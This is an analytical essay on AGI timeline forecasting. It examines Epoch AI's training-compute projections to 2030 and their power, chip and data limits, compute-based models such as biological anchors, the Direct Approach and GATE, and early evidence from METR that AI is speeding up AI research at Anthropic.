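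Grace and colleagues largely accept the objection. They note that experts in many fields have forecast poorly, and that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the combined answers. But they argue that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers at least know the technology. The argument from averages is weak here, because averaging doesn't remove an error shared by everyone who saw the same wording.

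Sarma and colleagues describe a test by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which researchers in his field became better calibrated over time, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. General forecasting skill evidently does not make up for unfamiliarity with a fast-moving field. Machine learning researchers' lack of forecasting training is a good reason to distrust an exact year such as 2047, but not a good reason to prefer the later dates that superforecasters gave in 2022.

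## Epoch AI's projection of training compute to 2030

Epoch AI measures training compute, counted in FLOP, and projects it forward, whereas surveys and Metaculus questions record what people believe about AGI. In August 2024, it considered a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, which would be 10,000 times larger than the run for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chips and data centres have since grown fast enough to keep such a run feasible. But some of the best models of 2026 needed far less compute than outsiders had assumed, so the largest feasible run may be a poor guide to the models that companies build.

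### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes two ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, counting a token each time the model processes it.

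The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B to compare the two methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

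Few leading developers disclose that much. If the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips are all guesses, the estimate can easily be several times too high or too low. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is one of these less certain estimates.

### Growth of four to five times a year

In 2022 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. In 2024, using a larger database, it recommended a figure of four to five times a year for both notable models in general and frontier models. It later estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

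Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal by 2030. The table starts from GPT-4 in 2023.

| Year | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI's 2024 projection used fourfold annual growth but started from that year's largest training runs, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six years of growth gives 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, slightly below the figure in the middle column.

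The slower rate in the table is a real possibility. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs, and says runs of much more than a year are unlikely. A company that trains for too long risks finishing behind a competitor that started later with better chips and methods. Without that third, growth would fall from 4.8 times a year to 2.8. The same analysis estimates that run length has grown 1.4 times a year, and removing that growth instead would leave 3.4 times a year. Either way, developers would have to add chips faster than before to stay on the old trend.

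### Four limits on a training run

In the August 2024 report, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
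| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside a training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Electric power.** Training Llama 3.1 required about 27 megawatts for the chips and their supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected the chips of 2030 to do four times as much work per unit of electricity. It expected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need around 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). All the data centres in the United States drew just over 20 GW on average at the time.

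Epoch AI then estimated how much power would be available for a single training run. It expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet services would need 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run would have about 8 GW, which is about 2 GW more than it would need. The full range of the estimate is 2 to 45 GW.

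Training compute depends as much on the length of the run as on the power supply. Epoch AI calculated that a 5 GW campus could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a run of more than 300 days, although elsewhere in its report it assumed a maximum of nine months. By 2025 it was reporting that frontier runs had settled at around two months. Doing the same computation in two months would take more than 20 GW, well above the central estimate of the power one company could get.

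Epoch AI assumed that nobody would expand the power supply beyond existing forecasts. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the power infrastructure for a large training run in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as its chips. The grid is harder to expand, because a new transmission line takes about ten years and connecting a new power plant was taking about five.

**Chip production.** A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s, or a smaller number of faster chips. If one company could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million H100s. The bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to that memory. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and its central estimate would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

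The public web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, which is about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024. Under a standard rule for using compute efficiently, a developer with 30 times the data should build a model 30 times larger, which multiplies the compute by 900. That would allow a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the projected size.

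The rest would have to come from other material. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add about 400 trillion more tokens, assuming 22 tokens for each image or second of video. That rate could plausibly be anything from 2 to 290, which is one reason the range for data is so wide. Developers can also train on text written by other models, known as synthetic data, though this roughly doubles the compute needed. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its estimate, which looks too cautious in hindsight because by 2025 it thought developers were using such data heavily.

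Delays inside a training run limit how much compute it can use. A model learns from its data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, so the next batch has to wait. Within a batch, signals pass through the model's layers in order, with a delay of microseconds each time the chips exchange results. These delays add up over millions of batches, and larger models have more layers. Bigger batches help, but past a certain size the extra data teaches the model very little. Even the lowest estimate of this limit is 15 times the compute of the projected run.

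Power was therefore likely to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Taking all four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. If the power available for training across several sites turned out to be at the bottom of the estimated range, the largest run of 2030 would be around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size that fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would reach in 2028. That would be a serious slowdown, though the run would still use a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4.

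Epoch AI called such a run feasible without trying to settle whether companies would pay for it. The cluster of chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI thought it at least plausible that companies would spend that much.

### The 2025 projections

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extended the same trends. It projects that the largest training run in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. The run would need about 10 GW of power. Shorter training runs could explain why this is more power for less compute than in the 2024 calculation.

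The report describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, but it is 200 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, the largest known.

Epoch AI made similar projections elsewhere in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW. In a study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW. The agreement between these projections adds little evidence, because Epoch AI produced them all by extending closely related trends.

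*AI in 2030* also looks more closely at whether anyone would pay for the compute. The leading AI companies' revenues had been growing about threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. Epoch AI named a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. AI that automates much of AI research could make growth faster or slower than the trend.

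### Chips, spending and data centres in 2026

The supply of computing power has grown quickly since then, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its latest measurements.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |

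Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Each year, chips also provide about 1.3 times as much compute for the same money as the year before. If spending grows three- or fourfold a year, compute therefore grows roughly four- to fivefold, which matches the growth rate Epoch AI found for training runs.

Chip supply looks less likely to be the obstacle to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's AI computing power in May was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The run would have needed nearly all of it. But if the total grows 2.5-fold each year, it will pass the required 100 million in early 2028.

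The leading AI companies' compute can't grow faster than the world's total for long, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 4.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their share rapidly for a few years, after which scaling at this pace would require an economic transformation.

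A single training run has more room to grow because it starts from a much smaller share. The 2024 report assumed that one run could use about 26% of the available AI chips, but *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run actually uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. Companies could therefore have attempted much larger runs, but they now also need those chips to serve paying customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for running models was growing much faster than the supply of computing power. This shortage gives companies a good reason not to tie up millions of chips in one run.

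### Smaller runs than outsiders thought

Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training, more than the 3.2 × 10²⁶ that fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives for 2025. The same growth rate gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, or 8 × 10²⁶ from Epoch AI's starting point.

Most of Anthropic's models used far less training compute than that. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms.

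An earlier sign of this came in March 2025, when Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a note by Ethan Mollick. Anthropic had contacted Mollick about an article and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, whereas Epoch AI projects the largest training runs. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the mid-sized Opus 4 models, and he halved an estimate of the hardware involved in response to the post. The disclosure therefore doesn't refute the projection, but it shows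 how unreliable estimates for closed models can be.

Errors of this size would lower the projection but not overturn it. Suppose that growth since 2020 appeared to be fivefold a year, but the estimates for 2026 were three times too high and those for 2020 were right. The true growth rate would be about 4.2 times a year. The lower starting point and slower growth would reduce the projection for 2030 to about a sixth of its original value, and a run of the size originally projected for that year would come about 15 months later. The real effect is probably smaller, because Kaplan's remark was about Claude, and estimates for models such as Llama come from published details.

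The disclosure is stronger evidence against the idea that the most capable model is the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. That may well happen, but Anthropic has shown that a company could reach the frontier in 2026 without exceeding that threshold. Epoch AI does not appear to have replied to Kaplan by 5 December, the day after the post.

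### Where the rest of the compute goes

Anthropic's training runs look oddly small next to its spending. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and, at $2 an hour, cost about $140 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The rest presumably went on serving customers, experiments, other training runs and building up capacity.

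Estimates of how AI companies divide their compute vary. Epoch AI has described AI's electricity use as split roughly equally among training, experiments and running models, while *AI in 2030* puts the share for running models at 60–80% of compute. Experiments don't produce released models, but Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so more chips could speed up progress even if nobody attempts a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

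Epoch AI gives an economic reason to expect the compute used for training and for running models to grow together. Up to a point, a company that spends ten times as much on training can get the same quality with a tenth as much compute per answer. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on running the model could instead spend 10 on each, getting the same results for 20 units rather than 101. The argument is sensible, but it applies to total training spending, which a company can divide among many models.

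Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the compute goes to generating those attempts, and sometimes to running a second model that judges them, so the formula of six operations per parameter per token no longer fits. According to one estimate, DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers. A calculation based only on the human-written tokens would miss nearly all of that compute.

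Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model without a larger initial training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN reports, so this stage does not explain why the totals were so low.

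FLOP counts are an ambiguous measure of training compute. Chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so two runs with the same FLOP count may need different amounts of hardware. It is also unclear how to count compute for a model trained on a larger model's outputs, because its own training may use little compute but depends on the larger model's run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces regular figures on how the company allocates its compute. These would help outsiders more than another estimate of a single run, especially if other companies published them too.

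### A projection of inputs

Epoch AI claims that if investors keep paying, the world can probably supply the electricity, chips and data for a training run of 1 or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The growth in supply since 2024 supports this, though it remains seriously doubtful that there will be enough power if training runs stay short. It is also unclear whether any company will want such a run. Anthropic's experience suggests that companies may get more from better methods and many smaller runs.

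The projection does not give a date for AGI, which *AI in 2030* defines as AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. The report states that scaling cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive, for two main reasons: existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and nobody knows how much more compute AGI needs or whether it also needs new algorithms.

In September 2025, the report listed proving a substantial new theorem without help among the tasks on which AI had not yet improved much with scale. A year later, an OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The compute trend had given no indication of whether this would take one year or ten.

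## From training compute to a date for AGI

Forecasters can turn a projection of training compute into a date for AGI if they estimate how much compute AGI needs. Better algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance, so they use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become twice as efficient since then, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

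In the simplest models, AGI arrives in the first year when this holds:

money spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain > effective FLOP required

The requirement on the right is the least certain of these numbers, and the best-known models differ greatly in how they estimate it.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain is the only known general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation was needed to produce it.

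Each comparison with nature is an "anchor". The lowest is the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which Cotra estimates at about 10²⁴ FLOP. *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI paper, repeats this estimate. The highest anchor is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between them are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain using 2020 methods. These depend on how long the network must act before it receives feedback on its performance, because learning from slower feedback requires more computation.

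Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. She then combined the result with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the resulting median date as 2050.

The date depends mostly on the assumption that training a machine takes about as much computation as one of these comparisons suggests. The lowest anchor, the computation of thirty years of human life, has already proved too low, at least with the algorithms used so far. GPT-4's training run used about twenty times that amount and Grok 4's about five hundred times, and neither model has transformed the economy. The central estimate, which Epoch AI reads as roughly 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, is over a hundred billion times the computation of GPT-4's run.

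Cotra shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* and described its numbers as "very much in flux". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended it as a way to set rough limits on the date. That defence is reasonable, although people mostly remembered the report for its median.

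*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the success of larger training runs but no longer considers its median date, in the 2050s, plausible. Newer inputs also bring forward the date from a related model by Tom Davidson. The original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year and predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* raises the growth rate to about 12-fold and lowers the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, which moves the date to around 2030. The lower requirement is based on a judgement that AI could already automate 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. That is evidence, but deriving a requirement from it also means guessing how much more compute the last tasks need than the first few per cent.

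### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on general AI, developed the Direct Approach at Epoch AI with Tamay Besiroglu. It uses measurements of how well language models predict text instead of a comparison with brains. *Direct Approach* (2023) presents the result as an upper bound on the compute needed, because there may be ways to automate a job that take less compute than imitating the people who do it.

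The method uses a hypothetical test in which a judge reads a text and tries to work out whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The judge can identify a poor model within a few sentences. If the judge would have to read more than a whole scientific paper to be 90% sure, the model counts as equal to a scientist. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* identifies the step from indistinguishable output to equal competence as the crucial assumption.

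A scaling law connects the judge's task to compute. In the version Epoch AI used, a model's average error in predicting the next token is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of human text that no model could predict. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The gap L − E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. Being 90% sure requires total evidence of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), so the judge needs roughly 2.2 / (L − E) tokens. Human judges are slower, and Epoch AI multiplied the number by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53.

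Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* puts the required length of text between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (80% interval), with a midpoint of about 21,000. At these middle values, the gap must shrink to about 0.0055, which takes around 10³⁴ FLOP under the scaling law. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then cut the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths, which lowers this rough estimate to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The full model runs many simulations with different values for every input.

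The compute estimate depends most on the required length of text. Under the scaling law, making a model convincing for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute, so the 80% interval for length covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute before the adjustment. Epoch AI polled its own staff for both the length interval and the slowdown factor, which no experiment had measured. The approach is more direct than a comparison with evolution, but it still relies on opinion for its most important numbers.

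Changing the other inputs has moved the date by decades. In 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted spending on training and progress in algorithms. Hadshar put those predictions into the model in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* and left its compute requirement unchanged.

| Inputs | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original inputs, 2023 | 2036 |
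| Epoch AI's final inputs | 2029 |
| Tournament experts' inputs | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters' inputs | 2065 |

Convergence Analysis reports a different median, 2033. The main update to the inputs came in October 2023, when Epoch AI decided that it had relied too much on the largest training runs. It raised the expected growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. With the final inputs, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2084. Superforecasters had expected spending to grow by only 6–11% a year, which is the biggest reason for their late date.

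### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, treats spending as both a cause and a result of AI progress. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes a planner who divides the money and chips to maximise people's consumption over time.

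The link between compute and automation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10%. Above a threshold C₀, the share is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

until C reaches T, when AI can do everything. The default value of T is 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, and the default settings put C₀ at about 10³⁰·⁵. Between the two, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 15% of all tasks.

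This requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because GATE lets a model make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer on each task. At the default settings, this can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 300. GATE also allows algorithms to become up to 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. With both gains at their maximum, a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough to automate the last task. That is only five times the size Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030.

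Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, says that even cautious assumptions consistently produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades (by about 2045). It advises against treating the results as precise predictions. With the default settings, the model immediately invests a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI development. The model's planner spends this much because full automation is certain in the basic model and the planner knows it.

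GATE assumes that enough compute and innovation will make every task automatable, so it can't provide evidence that they will. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace people in all work, including work that would need robots. Epoch AI took GATE's default compute requirement from Cotra's biological anchors report, so a date from GATE is not independent support for a date from that report, although the two models treat the economy very differently.

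### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Older studies cited in the GATE paper found that this compute halved every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. The paper places many tests on a single scale of ability, so models from different years can be compared even if they never took the same test. The higher figure may partly reflect improvements in the later stages of training, which studies of text or image prediction would miss.

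In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This measures the price of using a model, whereas the sixfold figure measures the compute needed to train one. The price can fall because chips get cheaper, because providers cut their profit margins, or because a company trains a small model, which is cheaper to run, to imitate a large one. That last method still requires the compute to train the large model.

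Price trends also vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found that they fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

Using the 13-fold figure as the algorithmic gain in a model of training would count cheaper chips twice, since they already contribute to the growth of training compute, and would treat price competition as progress towards AGI.

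### A worked example

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. Suppose that the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10²⁷ FLOP and that AGI would need 10³² FLOP with the algorithms of 2026, a gap of 100,000-fold. Both numbers are invented. Closing the gap would take log(100,000) / log(24), or about 3.6 years, so AGI would arrive in August 2030. By then the largest run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's projection for that year, and algorithms would have improved about 650-fold.

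The table shows what happens if the requirement is 1,000 times larger, or if training compute stops growing.

| Growth of training compute | AGI needs 10³² FLOP | AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold every year | August 2030 | October 2032 |
| Fourfold until the end of 2030, then none | August 2030 | March 2034 |
| None after 2026 | June 2033 | April 2037 |

A thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only 26 months if growth continues at 24-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Davidson's original model, the same error would move it by seven and a half years. Faster growth has therefore made the dates less sensitive to the requirement, which is unknown.

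The dates in the bottom two rows are probably too early. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow if the supply of compute stopped growing. The two growth rates may also overlap. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that most important software innovations work only at large scale. If so, part of the measured sixfold gain occurred only because companies kept building larger models, and it would not continue if models stopped growing.

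### Doubts about the requirement

Estimates of the training compute AGI would require differ so much that a sceptic could reasonably dismiss forecasts based on them. GATE allows a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is eight orders of magnitude. The usual reply is that exponential growth covers such a range quickly. Growth of eight orders of magnitude takes about six years at 24-fold a year, compared with about twenty years at 2.5-fold.

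This reply works for errors of two or three orders of magnitude but not for eight. Growth of 24-fold a year cannot last long enough, because training runs would reach the limits on power, chips and money early in the 2030s. Software may also have a limit. At sixfold a year, algorithms would reach the 10,000-fold improvement that GATE allows by default in just over five years. If the requirement is near the top of the range, the date depends on how growth continues after the present boom, which past trends do little to predict.

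A deeper objection is that compute may not be what AI lacks. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's first account of the Direct Approach, argued that error in predicting text does not measure human-level ability. A model might write a convincing paper about an experiment without being able to carry one out. A model might also do research without being able to write like a human researcher. An OpenAI model proved the Navier–Stokes result in 2026, and its writing did not have to pass for a mathematician's. That fits the method's claim to give an upper bound, but it also suggests that the ability to imitate papers is a poor guide to when AI will transform science.

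Defenders of compute-based models cite the history of AI. The GATE paper quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best in the end. The paper also argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for improvements in software. The record since 2020 supports this for the many abilities that already improve with scale. It is weaker evidence about abilities that AI does not yet have, and the date of AGI depends on when AI gains the last of these.

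The tournament's superforecasters evidently did not accept that enough compute would lead to transformative AI. The Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses their forecasts of spending and algorithms, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%. The direct question used a somewhat different threshold, growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, but this can hardly explain so large a gap. Their forecasts of the inputs were far too low, so their doubts about the method don't deserve much weight. Still, Hadshar's comparison shows that people can argue about growth rates for a long time when they really disagree about whether compute is enough.

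### What people at Epoch AI expect

Even with these models, Epoch AI as an institution gives no date for AGI. The interactive model's page warns that its outputs are not the authors' overall views, and GATE's documentation states that its predictions are not Epoch AI's forecasts. The *Epoch impact report 2025* adds that GATE still needs calibration with real data before it can produce realistic predictions. A headline such as "Epoch AI predicts AGI by 2029" would therefore be wrong, even though one model on Epoch AI's website has a median of 2029.

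Individual researchers at Epoch AI have given their own dates, which differ widely. In April 2025 Ege Erdil, now a former researcher there, expected AI that could do all remote work to arrive in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it within ten. He acknowledged that many of his colleagues expected it much sooner.

Erdil was the first author of the GATE paper, but this forecast starts from revenue. He estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely, and asked when AI revenue would reach that level. By extending the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue growth, he calculated that it would take seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and doubted that AI research could speed itself up enough to prevent this.

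A second calculation led to a similar date. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year might buy about 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly ten times the combined capacity of all human brains by Erdil's estimate.

The revenue argument is vulnerable to falling prices. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling as fast as Epoch AI found in 2026, AI could take over a job for a small fraction of the old wage, and revenue would stay well below $20 trillion even with full automation. Erdil replies that AI becomes slower and more expensive on long, complicated tasks. That fairly described the agents of early 2025, but the 20-year figure depends on it remaining true.

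In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from when Daniel Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, he, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil's median was 40 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was 4. Cotra's answer was much sooner than 2050, the median of her biological anchors model, so she was no longer using that median as her personal forecast.

Barnett expected AI to have large effects sooner than Erdil did. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gave transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043. The two debated this disagreement within the team in March 2025 on an Epoch AI podcast, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* Erdil's median date there for American economic growth above 5% a year was around 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That is at least ten years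 later than his date for the automation of remote work, so "Erdil's timeline" depends on which event is meant.

Other forecasts from Epoch AI's staff are more aggressive. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, the speakers discussed their projection that economic growth could reach 10% a year by 2035. They expected economists to find this insane and AI researchers to find it far too low. One speaker said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems, within five years. Mathematicians had a proof by November 2026, with AI's help.

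In Epoch AI's narrower forecast, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picked tasks from their own work, including rebuilding the interactive web page for GATE, and estimated when AI would do each well enough to be useful in practice. For one task, the researcher estimated a 50% chance by mid-2028. The researcher did not expect to lose the job by early 2029, even if AI could do the tasks by then.

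## The dispute over AI that speeds up AI research

In one exchange, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave median dates 36 years apart for AI that can do nearly all remote work. A large part of that gap comes from disagreement about whether AI can speed up AI research enough to fit many years of progress into one or two. The argument for short timelines goes roughly like this:

1. AI is already making AI research faster.
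2. The speed-up grows as models become more capable, so progress feeds on itself.
3. The other things research needs, such as computing power, time for experiments and good judgement, do not hold it back for long.
4. AI therefore matches people at most intellectual work within a few years.

If AI speeds up research by a constant factor, AGI arrives somewhat sooner, but progress isn't explosive. If the speed-up grows until chips run short, progress settles at a faster pace. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an AI good at research would soon be good at other office work, which is plausible but a separate claim.

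### Anthropic's pace of progress

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. It reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

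EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

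The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, and METR itself does not hold it firmly.

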